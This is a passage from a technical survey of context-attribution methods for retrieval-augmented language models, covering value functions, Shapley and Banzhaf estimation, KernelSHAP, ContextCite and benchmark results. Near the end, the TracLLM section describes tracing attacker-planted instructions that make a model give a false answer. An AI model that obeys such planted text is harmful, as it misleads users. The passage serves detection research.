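Li and colleagues propose marking an answer as "low-evidence" if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, reasoning that the model then either already knew the answer or had only irrelevant passages. But leave-one-out scores are also low when the prompt states every necessary fact twice, even if the answer came entirely from the prompt. The threshold also applies to a sum over tokens, so a 200-token answer reaches it with an average divergence of 0.0001 bits per token.

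### Writing a new answer for each subset

When the model's probabilities are unavailable, one can let it write a new answer from each subset and compare the texts. Naudot and colleagues turn the answer from the full prompt, R, and the answer from the subset, Rₛ, into embeddings E(R) and E(Rₛ), and use the cosine of the angle between them:

v(S) = E(R) · E(Rₛ) / (‖E(R)‖ × ‖E(Rₛ)‖).

Comparing answers by embedding similarity requires only the model's written output and a separate embedding model. In one experiment, the units were a patient's symptoms and the answer was a likely disease. Unlike teacher forcing, this method can treat a rephrased answer as nearly unchanged. However, two sentences can have similar embeddings and still disagree on the one word that matters, such as a year.

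Results from Nematov and colleagues give some idea of the problem, although they compared answers with reference answers rather than with each other. On Natural Questions, two of their models had the same average cosine similarity, 0.38, but a language model acting as judge accepted 64 per cent of one model's answers and 72 per cent of the other's. On a set of biomedical questions, similarities were between 0.87 and 0.88, while acceptance ranged from 73 to 84 per cent. Nematov and colleagues suspect that the figures on Natural Questions are low because its reference answers are very short. They also used a different embedding model for each set, which may partly explain the gap between 0.38 and 0.87.

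A language model can also grade the new answer directly. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, whose aim is to pay websites for their part in AI search results, define this value function in three steps:

1. The search model writes an answer from the sources in S.
2. A judge model grades that answer from 0 to 1.
3. v(S) is this grade minus the grade of an answer written from no sources.

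When a judge grades the answers, each subset requires one generation and one grading, but no access to probabilities. The judge's instructions can cover correctness, relevance or completeness, and can include a reference answer. The grade does not take the original answer into account, so v stays high if a subset leads the model to a different answer that is just as good. The scores therefore describe which sources make good answers possible, rather than which ones produced the answer the user saw.

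The simplest version replaces the judge with a fixed test of correctness, such as whether the new answer exactly matches the reference. Such a v is easy to interpret, but its value changes only when the answer changes from wrong to right. A sentence that raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.55 to 0.95 may therefore receive a score of zero. Huo and colleagues compared their log-probability with exact match and with edit similarity, which measures how many characters would have to change, and report that log-probability led to the best code completion. Its finer scale is a likely reason.

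*TokenShapley* (2025) also uses a v of 0 or 1, but computes it with a simple predictor instead of the language model. The predictor finds the stored context tokens that best match the current point in the answer and takes a vote among them. v(S) is 1 if the predictor, using only the tokens in S, picks the token that the language model generated. Scoring many subsets then takes little computation, but the result describes the language model only to the extent that the predictor imitates it.

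### When the same prompt gives different answers

Regenerating the answer introduces randomness, because language models usually sample each token according to its probability. Two runs on the same subset can therefore give different texts and different values of v. Naudot and colleagues worked out which axioms still hold if the software generates a new answer every time the Shapley formula needs v(S). They considered efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition, but left out additivity because they never add value functions.

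Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(all sources) − v(no sources). This fails when two runs on the same subset give different values, because the intermediate values no longer cancel. With two sentences, A's score contains +½ v({A}) and B's score contains −½ v({A}). If the run used for A's score gives 0.9 and the run used for B's gives 0.7, these terms add up to 0.1 instead of cancelling.

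Naudot and colleagues find that symmetry and the null-player condition still hold, but only conditionally. A sentence scores zero if adding it never changes any observed value, but with random answers this hardly ever happens, even for an irrelevant sentence. Their proof of symmetry is also weaker than it appears because it reuses Shapley's argument, which assumes one value per subset. When answers are generated anew each time, two sentences can meet the stated condition and still score differently, because repeated runs on subsets containing both or neither can give different values.

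They solve this by caching. The software generates one answer per subset, stores its value, and reuses that value wherever the subset appears. This makes v an ordinary function again, so all three axioms hold.

Caching makes the errors in different sentences' scores cancel when the scores are added up, but it does not make any single score more accurate. The formula for one sentence's score uses every subset of the sources exactly once, whether or not the subset contains that sentence. The score therefore depends on one random draw per subset and is equally noisy whether the software stores the values or generates new ones. An irrelevant sentence can still have a score well away from zero, and a second cache, filled from scratch, can give a different ranking. Naudot and colleagues warn that cached scores may make the model seem less random than it is in use.

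Generating several answers per subset and averaging their values reduces the noise. Naudot and colleagues object that this does not restore efficiency if the software draws new answers each time it uses a subset. This is true for any finite number of draws, although the discrepancy shrinks as the number grows. Computing each subset's average once and caching it reduces the noise and restores efficiency, but requires several times as many runs.

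### When equivalent answers get different grades

A judge's grades can be consistent and still wrong. Patel and colleagues report two answers to a question about whether the writer Connie May Fowler was a memoirist. Both said she was and cited the same two memoirs, so a human reader would consider them equivalent. Over ten runs, the judge gave the first answer a mean grade of 0.3 and the second a mean of 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.0 for each. The gap therefore came from small differences in wording rather than random variation.

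The search model wrote the first answer from four relevant sources and the second from the same kind of material plus one irrelevant source, so the irrelevant source appears to add 0.7. Patel and colleagues used six sources per question. With six sources, the Shapley formula gives a subset of four a weight of 1/30, so this one error adds about 0.02 to the irrelevant source's score. For methods of this type, they set scores below 0.05 to zero, which would remove one such error but not three in the same direction.

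One pair of answers is enough to show that grading errors can be large, but not how common they are. Grading the same text again doesn't help because the grade never changes, but averaging the grades of several differently worded answers from the same subset of sentences might. Patel and colleagues instead have the judge rate how well each source supports each point of the original answer, and calculate v from those ratings. This avoids grading whole answers, but it also drops the ablations, so the scores measure support rather than causation.

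### What deletion does to the prompt

Every value function except those computed from fixed ratings or a substitute predictor requires running the model with some text deleted, and deleting a sentence can change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John. The shortened prompt then contains a false statement that was not in any document, and the model may rely on it.

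With leave-one-out, this problem arises only when the sentence about Charlie is deleted. It arises far more often when computing the Shapley value, because the third sentence is added before the second in half of all orders. When the context consists of several titled documents, Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep a document's title in the prompt as long as at least one of its sentences remains, which often lets a reader or a model tell whom "he" means. However, the first sentence added from a document also brings in its title, so that sentence receives credit for whatever the title adds.

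Many of the shortened prompts are also unlike the prompts the system receives in use. With 20 retrieved sentences, a fifth of the weight in each sentence's Shapley value goes to prompts that contain at most three of the others. Some prompts include the instruction to answer from the documents but no documents. If the original answer began "According to the documents", that phrase becomes much less likely in such a prompt, and the sentences share the credit for restoring it, regardless of their content.

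Deleting a sentence also shifts everything after it towards the start, and models do not use all positions equally. Patel and colleagues tested 30 questions with two relevant sources each. The overlap between their scores and human labels was 0.12 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the relevant sources came first than when the order was random. They now shuffle the sources before each call so that no source is always favoured by its position. This replaces a systematic error with a random one, which averages out only over many calls.

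The alternative is to replace the sentence with a placeholder such as "[sentence removed]". This marks the gap, so a model has less reason to connect "He" with John, and a placeholder as long as the missing sentence also keeps the later text in the same position. But a placeholder is unusual text. A model might comment on the missing material or refuse to answer, and the measured effect would then include its reaction to the placeholder. Whether deletion or a placeholder distorts the score less probably depends on the model. Scoring a few answers both ways would show whether the choice changes the ranking.

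Shilpika and colleagues avoid both by averaging over possible replacements. To score one token of the prompt, they calculate

log [p(R | full prompt) / p(R | prompt with that token unknown)].

The denominator is the average probability of the original answer when each token in the vocabulary is put in that position, weighted by how likely the model considers that token given the rest of the prompt. The prompt keeps its length, and most of the weight goes to replacements that fit. A negative score means the answer would be more likely, on average, with other tokens in that position.

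This changes the meaning of the score. If the rest of the prompt makes a token easy to guess, the average consists almost entirely of that same token, so the token's score is close to zero even if the model relies on it. Deleting the token could still have a large effect.

Shilpika and colleagues tested the method only for single tokens, on seven short prompts and eight models with fewer than two billion parameters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a ten-token sentence has about 10⁴⁷ possible replacements, so applying it to sentences would require a small sample of plausible substitutes.

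## Estimating the scores from a sample of subsets

Computing exact Shapley values for 20 retrieved sentences takes more than a million model runs, too many to be practical for tracing one answer. Software therefore runs the model on a small random sample of subsets and estimates the values from the results. It can average marginal contributions over random orderings of the sentences, or fit a linear model to v and use the weights as scores. With either method, a different random sample gives different scores, even when v itself has no noise.

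### Random orders

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value, but uses a random selection of orders:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and on the prompt with no sentences.
2. Draw a random order of the n sentences.
3. Add the sentences in that order, run the model after each addition, and record the change in v.
4. Repeat for m orders and average each sentence's changes.

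Every order starts from the same empty prompt and ends at the same full prompt, so each one needs only n − 1 new runs. The total for m orders is m(n − 1) + 2, so 100 orders of 20 sentences take 1,902 runs.

In the Mira Dahl example, suppose the software draws three orders: ACB, CBA and BAC. Sentence A completes the answer in two of them and C in one, so the estimates are 2/3 for A, 0 for B and 1/3 for C. The exact values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The estimates add up to 1, but B and C get different scores even though they are interchangeable. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate.

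After ten random orders, there is still a 16 per cent chance that B has completed none of them and has a score of 0.

### How the error shrinks and how to report it

If a sentence's contribution has standard deviation σ across orders, the average over m random orders has a standard error of

σ / √m.

B contributes 1 in a sixth of the orders and 0 in the rest, so σ is 0.37. The standard error is 0.12 after ten orders, 0.037 after 100 and 0.012 after 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. In practice σ is unknown and has to be estimated from the recorded contributions. After 100 orders, a typical report for B would be 0.17 ± 0.07 (95 per cent confidence interval).

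Comparing two sentences requires the standard error of the difference between their scores. No single order gives credit to both A and B, so a sample that overstates A's score tends to understate B's. After 100 orders, the standard error of the difference is 0.076. Treating the two errors as independent would give 0.060 and make the ranking look more certain than it is. The simplest correction is to subtract B's contribution from A's within each order and compute the standard error of the mean difference.

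Wang and Jia state a related rule for rankings. If every score lies within ε of its exact value, two sources whose exact values differ by at least 2ε cannot change places. Sentences whose estimates differ by less than 2ε are best reported as tied. None of these intervals covers errors in v itself, such as a judge's mistaken grade or the effect of a pronoun whose referent was removed, and sampling more orders does not reduce those errors.

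### Stopping early and changing the subset sizes

Truncated Monte Carlo stops evaluating an order once v is within a chosen tolerance of its value for the full prompt, and gives the remaining sentences a contribution of 0 in that order. If the retriever adds 17 irrelevant sentences to the three about Mira Dahl, a random order reaches v = 1 after about 12 of the 20 sentences on average, so truncation cuts the runs per order from 19 to about 12.

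This shortcut is safe in the example because v never changes after it reaches 1. A log-probability, however, might happen to reach its full-prompt value before a misleading sentence lowers it and another sentence restores it. Truncation would then give those two sentences a contribution of 0 for that ordering, and averaging over more orderings would not remove the bias.

Beta Shapley is based on the observation that very small and very large subsets often contribute most to the variance of the estimates. As Nematov and colleagues describe it, the software draws a subset size from a beta distribution, which has two adjustable shape parameters. It then draws a random subset of that size and measures the effect of adding a source to it. Each measurement takes two runs and usually informs only one source's score.

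When both of Beta Shapley's parameters are 1, every subset size is equally likely to be sampled, and the average marginal contribution converges on the Shapley value. Other settings favour some sizes, so the average converges on a different score. Taking more samples makes the estimate of that score more precise without bringing it closer to the Shapley value. Because its scores can differ from the Shapley value in this way, Wang and Jia class Beta Shapley with the semivalues, the rules that satisfy all of Shapley's axioms except efficiency.

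### A linear fit to every subset gives Banzhaf values

A linear surrogate model predicts v(S) from an intercept and one weight per sentence:

u(S) = β₀ + Σ βᵢ, summed over the sentences i in S.

Ordinary least squares picks the β that minimise the sum of [v(S) − u(S)]². If that sum covers all 2ⁿ subsets, counts each equally and includes no penalty, the weights are exactly the Banzhaf values. *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (Hammer and Holzman, 1992) proves this. Raising β₀ raises every prediction by the same amount, so at the best fit the errors must average zero over all subsets. Raising βᵢ raises only the predictions for subsets that contain i, so the errors must average zero over those too, and hence over the subsets without i. The difference between the average with i and the average without i must therefore be the same for u and v. For u this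 difference is βᵢ, because every other sentence appears equally often in both groups of subsets. For v it is the average marginal contribution of i, which is the Banzhaf value.

In the Mira Dahl example, v averages 3/4 over the four subsets with A and 0 over the four without, so A's weight is 3/4. It averages 1/2 over the subsets with B and 1/4 over those without, so B's weight is 1/4, and so is C's. These weights are the Banzhaf values calculated earlier. The intercept is −1/4.

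Hammer and Holzman's formula for products gives the same result from the earlier breakdown of v into simple games. If each x is 1 when its sentence is present and 0 otherwise, that breakdown is

x_A x_B + x_A x_C − x_A x_B x_C.

The best linear fit to a product of two variables gives each a weight of 1/2, and the best fit to a product of three gives each 1/4. A therefore receives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4, and B receives 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

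Hammer and Holzman's theorem covers any real-valued function of subsets, including a log-probability, but they state its corollary about the Banzhaf index only for functions whose values are all 0 or 1 and never fall when a source is added. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) credits them with the general result and adds an alternative proof, whereas *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) says their result covers only the restricted class and presents the general regression as new. *Kernel Banzhaf* then estimates the values by solving the regression on a small sample of subsets.

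The same difference of averages can be estimated directly, a method Wang and Jia call maximum sample reuse. The software draws subsets by tossing a fair coin for each source, then subtracts the mean of v over the sampled subsets without i from the mean over those with i. Every run contributes to every source's score, whereas measuring marginal contributions one source at a time uses each pair of runs for a single source. For a given accuracy, Wang and Jia's bound on the number of runs is lower with sample reuse by a factor of n, which is 20 for 20 sentences. They assume that v lies between 0 and 1, so the bounds don't carry over directly to log-probabilities. They also prove that only the Banzhaf value has an estimator of this form, so no way of drawing subsets makes the plain difference of averages equal the Shapley value.

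### KernelSHAP's weights and constraints

A linear fit can still produce Shapley values if it weights the subsets differently and meets two constraints. Hammer and Holzman quote this result from work by Charnes and others in 1985. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee built KernelSHAP on it, to explain which input features drive a model's output. For a subset of size s, the weight is

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)],

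where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full prompts. In effect, their weight is infinite and the fit has to match both exactly. This requires β₀ = v(no sources), and the weights βᵢ must add up to v(all sources) − v(no sources), which is the efficiency axiom.

With three sentences, the weight is 1/3 for every subset of one or two. The intercept is 0 and the three weights must add up to 1. Writing a, b and c for the weights of A, B and C, the squared errors for the six subsets add up to

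a² + b² + c² + (a + b − 1)² + (a + c − 1)² + (b + c)².

Because b and c play identical roles, both equal (1 − a)/2 at the minimum, and the sum reduces to a² + 2(1 − a)². This is smallest at a = 2/3, which gives b = c = 1/6, the Shapley values. The two fits make the following predictions:

| Sentences in the prompt | v | Equal-weight fit (Banzhaf) | KernelSHAP fit (Shapley) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
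| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B or C | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| A and B, or A and C | 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both fits predict a substantial value for A alone, although its true value is zero. The KernelSHAP fit has the larger total squared error, 0.67 against 0.50, because it must exactly match the values of the empty and full subsets.

In this example the six subsets between the end points have equal weight, so the constraints alone make the fit return the Shapley values. The weights begin to affect the scores with four sentences. Suppose the fourth is the irrelevant one about Orvik's town hall. Hammer and Holzman show that adding the constraints to an equal-weight fit shifts every Banzhaf value by the same amount, here −1/16. The irrelevant sentence would then score −1/16, which violates the null-player axiom. With KernelSHAP's weights it scores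 0.

To avoid running every subset, KernelSHAP draws a sample:

1. Run the model on the full and empty prompts.
2. Draw a size s from 1 to n − 1, with probability proportional to (n − 1) / [s(n − s)], and then a random subset of that size.
3. Run the model on that subset and record v.
4. Repeat for m subsets, then fit the β by least squares under the two constraints.

Estimating the scores from m sampled subsets takes m + 2 runs. The sampling probabilities already include the weights, so each sampled subset counts equally in the fit. With 20 sentences, 30 per cent of the sampled subsets contain either a single sentence or all but one, and only 3 per cent contain exactly ten. The coin tosses used for Banzhaf values mostly produce subsets of about ten sentences and very rarely produce subsets with a single sentence or all but one.

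This estimator converges on the Shapley values as m grows, but Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, could not prove that it is unbiased for a finite sample. They therefore built a variant that is provably unbiased. The fit depends on how often each pair of sources appears together in the sample, and the variant replaces these observed frequencies with their exact expected values. Its variance falls in proportion to 1/m, so its standard error falls in proportion to 1/√m, as it does for random orders.

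They then ran both versions 250 times on one prediction of a person's income from census data. Nearly all of the error was variance, and they recommend the original version because it had much less. Its variance is probably lower because its fit adjusts for which subsets happened to be drawn. If v is exactly linear, the original recovers the right weights from any sufficiently varied sample, while the variant still has sampling error.

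Covert and Lee also propose drawing subsets in complementary pairs, so that whenever the software runs {A, B}, it also runs the prompt with all the other sentences. Every sentence then appears in exactly half of the sampled prompts. Pairing also keeps interactions between two sentences from adding sampling error, although interactions among three or more still can. Because the total is fixed, the fit depends only on the difference between v(S) and v of its complement. If two sentences add value only when both are present, this difference is a linear function of which of the two are in S, so a linear model fits it exactly.

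Covert and Lee could guarantee an improvement from paired sampling only for their unbiased variant, and only when v meets a certain condition. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing also helps the original estimator, and that the errors of the paired estimates approach a normal distribution, which justifies ordinary confidence intervals for large samples. For a single answer, it is simpler to divide the sampled pairs into several batches, fit each separately and use the spread of the results to estimate the error.

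### ContextCite's sparse linear model

*ContextCite* brought linear surrogates to sentences in a prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted the idea from earlier methods for input features and training examples. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw random ablations, keeping or dropping each sentence with equal probability.
2. Compute the probability of the original answer under each ablation and convert it to a logit.
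3. Fit a linear model to the logits with LASSO, a form of least squares that penalises large weights.
4. Use the weights as the sentences' scores.

For m ablations, LASSO minimises

(1/m) × Σ [v(S) − u(S)]² + λ × Σ |βᵢ|.

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. LASSO sets a small weight to exactly zero if keeping it would add more to the penalty than it would subtract from the squared error.

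The penalty makes it possible to use fewer ablations than there are sentences. In the Antarctica example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 ablations for 98 sentences. Ordinary least squares would have to determine 99 numbers from 32 equations, and infinitely many solutions would fit perfectly. The LASSO penalty favours solutions in which most weights are zero, which is a good assumption if few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that even long contexts typically had only a handful of relevant sentences, defined as those whose removal changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. On a news summarisation task and on Natural Questions, LASSO accurately predicted the effects of new ablations after a few runs, when ordinary least squares still had large errors.

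In the Antarctica example, the logits fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the two influential sentences being present or absent. The effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model was adequate. Although 98 sentences form 4,753 pairs, an irrelevant pair is unlikely to match a clear four-cluster pattern across 32 random ablations. If many sentences each had a small effect, 32 ablations would be too few to tell them apart. Even with few relevant sentences, an irrelevant one can receive some weight if it happens to be present in mostly the same ablations as a relevant one.

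Since every subset is equally likely, the algorithm would give the Banzhaf values of the logit if it used all subsets and no penalty. In the Mira Dahl example, with all eight subsets and v equal to 0 or 1, the penalty lowers every weight by the same amount, but not below zero. If that amount is 0.1, the scores are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. If it is 0.3, they are 0.45, 0 and 0, and the explanation omits both sentences that name the river. A sentence that *ContextCite* scores at zero may therefore still have had a modest effect.

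Like Banzhaf values, the scores mostly reflect a sentence's effect in prompts about half the full length. With 98 sentences, about 95 per cent of the ablations keep between 39 and 59 of them. Using the scores to predict what happens when one sentence is removed from the full prompt assumes that the sentence has the same effect there as in the shorter prompts.

Other weightings produce other scores. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) gives an ablation more weight the closer its text is to the full prompt, and uses the absolute values of the fitted coefficients as scores. These scores are neither Shapley nor Banzhaf values, and they don't show whether a sentence raised or lowered v.

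### Tests against exact values on ten documents

Nematov and colleagues measured how well these estimators work in RAG. They took 100 questions each from Natural Questions and the biomedical set BioASQ, and paired each question with ten documents. Five were relevant, four were on topic but didn't help answer the question, and one was unrelated. Three small models, with three to eight billion parameters, wrote the answers. Every method scored subsets by log-probability, even *ContextCite*, which normally uses the logit.

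In their first experiment, Nematov and colleagues compared exact Shapley values, computed from all 1,024 subsets, with estimates based on 32, 64 or 100 subset values. KernelSHAP came closest, followed by *ContextCite*, then truncated Monte Carlo, with Beta Shapley and leave-one-out last. With 100 values, the two linear methods, KernelSHAP and *ContextCite*, had correlations above 0.95 with the exact scores. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of documents, was above 0.7 on BioASQ and above 0.6 on Natural Questions.

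A tau of 0.6 means that 9 of the 45 pairs of documents are in the wrong order. The correlation can still be high because it probably compares the scores themselves, in which case a few documents with large scores dominate it. The wrongly ordered pairs are probably mostly documents with small scores. For about 80 per cent of questions, most methods also ranked the same document first as the exact values did.

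The limit of 32 values explains much of the gap between linear fits and random orders. Each order of ten documents takes nine new runs, so without truncation 32 values cover only about three orders. A linear fit uses all 32 values to estimate every document's score. Beta Shapley barely improved with more samples and sometimes got worse, which is consistent with convergence to a different score. *ContextCite* came close to the Shapley values even though its sampling is designed to estimate Banzhaf values, which suggests that Shapley and Banzhaf scores were similar for these documents.

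In the second experiment, Nematov and colleagues searched all sets of k documents for the one whose joint removal lowered v the most. They calculated each method's precision as the share of that set that appeared among the method's k highest-scoring documents. The table gives the range of this precision across the three models and k from 2 to 5.

| Method | Subset values used | Natural Questions | BioASQ |
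|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.78–0.82 |
| KernelSHAP | 32 | 0.67–0.75 | 0.73–0.79 |
| KernelSHAP | 100 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.77–0.83 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 0.65–0.73 | 0.72–0.76 |
| ContextCite | 100 | 0.73–0.82 | 0.77–0.81 |
| Truncated Monte Carlo | 32 | 0.58–0.70 | 0.67–0.75 |
| Truncated Monte Carlo | 100 | 0.65–0.76 | 0.72–0.79 |
| Beta Shapley | 32 | 0.51–0.66 | 0.64–0.69 |
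| Beta Shapley | 100 | 0.56–0.66 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.65–0.76 |

Choosing documents at random would give an average precision of 0.2 for k = 2 and 0.5 for k = 5. On Natural Questions with k = 5, leave-one-out scored 0.59 to 0.61, only slightly better than chance, while exact Shapley values scored 0.74 to 0.78.

Exact Shapley values still missed between a fifth and a third of the documents in the most damaging sets. Better sampling can't fix this, because these scores have no sampling error. The misses occur because, as noted earlier, the sum of individual scores need not predict the effect of removing documents together. For the same reason, an estimate can do better on this test than the exact value it approximates. For the Llama model on Natural Questions with k = 2, *ContextCite* with 100 values reached 0.82 and exact Shapley reached 0.79. With only 100 questions,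 though, a difference of two or three points may be due to chance.

These results are all for documents, and sentences are harder to sample. A linear model of ten documents has 11 parameters, so 32 values are almost three times as many as it needs. A model of 50 sentences has 51 parameters, so 32 values are too few for an unpenalised fit such as KernelSHAP to have a unique solution. Nematov and colleagues' results therefore support using about 100 runs for ten documents, but they don't show that 100 runs are enough for the sentences in them.

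### Averaging repeated fits

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a way to get more accurate scores from the same number of language model runs. The method runs the model once on each of N subsets and stores the results. It then draws many smaller samples from this pool, fits KernelSHAP to each, and averages the fits, which requires no further model runs. One version draws the smaller samples at random, and another draws them in complementary pairs.

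They tested both versions on 200 web search questions with five documents each, using ten stored results per fit. The paired version of repeated fitting came closest to the exact Shapley values. A single KernelSHAP fit with complementary pairs varied least over ten repetitions, but they chose repeated fitting because they judged it stable enough and more accurate. With a pool of 20 subsets, the gain over a single fit was statistically significant with about 40 or more repeated fits.

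Five documents have only 32 subsets, so a pool of 20 already holds most of them, and 12 more runs would give exact values. The paper's own rule of thumb, ten runs per document up to the number of possible subsets, would require all 32. The test therefore shows the gain in a case where an approximation is unnecessary. The main experiments used ten documents and 100 runs, about a tenth of the subsets. In a separate test that masked input tokens in order of their documents' importance, all the KernelSHAP variants performed about equally well, so repeated fitting made little difference there too.

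Two hundred fits from one pool reuse the same model runs, so they are not independent, and dividing their spread by √200 would greatly understate the error. A reliable standard error requires several pools, each built from new model runs.

Ten runs per source would mean 200 runs for 20 sentences and 980 for the 98 sentences about Antarctica. Picov and Goru describe their own budget, c × log K, as logarithmic in the number of sources. K and c are settings that depend on the number of sentences. But in their tests with four or more sentences, setting c equal to the number of sentences gave the best results. The number of runs then grows slightly faster than the number of sentences. For 11 sentences it is about 21, nearly twice the number used for leave-one-out.

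### When a new random seed changes the ranking

Changing the seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator, makes the software draw different subsets. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, measured how much this alters the scores of individual tokens in text classifiers, using the same estimators as for RAG systems. For one restaurant review, two runs of KernelSHAP with 200 samples each highlighted different words as the reasons for the same prediction.

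Yang repeated each estimate with five seeds and calculated the average rank correlation between the results, where 1 means identical rankings:

| Estimator | Restaurant reviews | Time per text | Sentence pairs | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 1.9 s | 0.06 | 0.3 s |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 3.5 s | 0.24 | 2.0 s |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 33 s | 0.52 | 20 s |
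| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 123 s | 0.76 | 89 s |
| Random orders, 25 samples | 0.84 | 184 s | 0.75 | 128 s |

The sentence pairs come from a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another. A random order takes about one run per token while a KernelSHAP sample takes one run, so the two estimators' sample counts are not comparable, and running time is a better measure of computation. On the reviews, random orders took about 50 per cent more time than KernelSHAP but gave much more stable rankings. On the sentence pairs, KernelSHAP was equally stable and faster. Nematov and colleagues' ranking of the methods on ten documents may therefore not hold for larger numbers of sources.

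Rank correlation over all tokens is a severe test, because most tokens in a review probably have almost no effect and their relative order is then close to random. But the top of the ranking was unstable too. With 200 samples, runs with two different seeds shared on average only 1.1 of their five highest-scoring tokens on the reviews and 1.8 on the sentence pairs. With 8,000 samples, they shared 3.7 and 4.1. Rankings were less stable for longer texts, which *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023), an earlier publication of the same work, attributes to the larger number of samples that longer texts need.

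A RAG prompt usually has more sentences than Nematov and colleagues had documents, but far fewer sentences than tokens, so the stability of sentence scores probably lies between these results. Anyone who relies on the scores for a particular answer can check their stability by repeating the estimate with a new seed. If the top three sentences differ between the two runs, the sample was too small to identify them.

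## Methods that cut the number of model calls further

Sampling reduces the number of model runs needed to score one answer from a million to a few hundred, which is still too many for a search engine that has to score every answer. Methods that need fewer runs change the problem being solved, and so change what the scores mean. Some score groups of sentences rather than single ones. Others replace v with a function whose Shapley values are easy to compute, predict the effect of removing text without removing it, or use leave-one-out scores instead of Shapley values.

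### Scoring groups before sentences

Suppose a prompt contains 100 sentences in ten documents. Treating each document as one source cuts the number of subsets from about 10³⁰ to 1,024. Software can then score only the sentences inside the two or three documents that matter. Researchers applied this scheme to language models in 2023, scoring documents first and then the words inside them.

In the second stage, a document's sentences join one at a time while every other document is either entirely present or entirely absent. Averaging over such orders gives the Owen value, a variant of Shapley's rule for players who come in groups. For Mira Dahl, it drops two of the six orders, and the scores depend on which sentences share a document:

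| Grouping | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (Shapley value) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A alone, B with C | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A with B, C alone | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

In the last row, C joins either before the other two or after both, so it never completes the answer. C states the same fact as B and scores 0 only because it comes from a different document.

The scheme assumes that a document with a low score contains no important sentence. This assumption fails if a document has one helpful sentence and one misleading sentence whose effects cancel. The document then gets a low score, and the software discards both sentences without examining them.

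Ye and Yoganarasimhan instead cluster documents with similar embeddings, compute a Shapley value for each cluster as if it were one document, and divide it equally among the cluster's members. Eight reviews in four clusters need 16 subset values instead of 256. The method assumes that similar documents contribute equally, but "Orvik lies on the river Lenna" and a false sentence naming another river would probably have similar embeddings and so receive the same score, even though one makes the answer more likely and the other makes it less likely.

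Clustering changes the scores even when the members are interchangeable. Putting B and C in one cluster gives the second row of the table, where A loses credit to them. The difference grows as more sentences repeat the same fact. If five sentences named the river, A's exact Shapley value would be 5/6, but with those five in one cluster it would still be 1/2.

### Searching a long prompt by halves

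Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, use groups to search for the K passages that contributed most to an output. Their main application is finding text that an attacker has planted in a long prompt. The search works as follows:

1. Halve the text repeatedly until there are more than K groups.
2. Score each group, for example by its Shapley value.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
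4. Halve each remaining group and return to step 2, until every group is a single passage.

With 200 passages and K = 5, the search starts with eight groups of 25 and takes six rounds. With five random orders per round, it needs at most 290 runs, compared with about 1,000 for five orders of all 200 passages. The number of runs grows logarithmically with the number of passages. The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in runs when the early rounds, where the groups are long, take up most of the computation.

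The search can use leave-one-out or other scores in step 2, but its main version uses a form of Shapley sampling that averages only the largest of a group's marginal contributions, for example the top 20 per cent. Wang and colleagues explain this with the sentences "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". Each sentence helps the model conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie only if the other is already in the prompt, so an ordinary average halves its score.

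The change makes the scores better for detection and worse for dividing credit. In the Mira Dahl example, the largest of each sentence's six contributions is 1, so A, B and C would all score 1 and the total would be 3 instead of 1. Keeping only the largest values also gives an irrelevant passage a positive score when its contributions vary randomly around zero.

Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every responsible passage if the output requires all of them or if any one of them is sufficient. The proof assumes that K is at least the number of responsible passages and that v is 1 if the model gives the same output and 0 otherwise. The Mira Dahl example fits neither case, because the answer needs A and either B or C.

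One test of TracLLM used documents of about 11,000 words, with an instruction to give a false answer planted at five random places. TracLLM took 404 seconds per answer, and 94 per cent of the passages it returned contained planted text. Ordinary Shapley sampling took 456 seconds and reached 68 per cent. Running the model on each passage alone also reached 94 per cent and took 4.2 seconds, almost a hundred times faster than TracLLM. This shortcut works when one planted instruction is enough to produce the false answer, but it would fail on the sentences about Alice and Bob.

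### A value function that is easy to solve

MaxShapley, which Patel and colleagues published in December 2025, computes exact Shapley values without going through the subsets. It can do this because its v has a special form. A judge model first splits the answer into key points, then rates from 0 to 1 how well each source supports each point. The value of a subset is

v(S) = Σ wⱼ × (the highest rating for point j among the sources in S), summed over all key points j.

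The weights wⱼ set how much each point counts, and Patel and colleagues used equal weights in their tests. By additivity, a source's Shapley value is the weighted sum of its Shapley values for the separate points. The only remaining problem is how to divide the maximum for each point among the sources.

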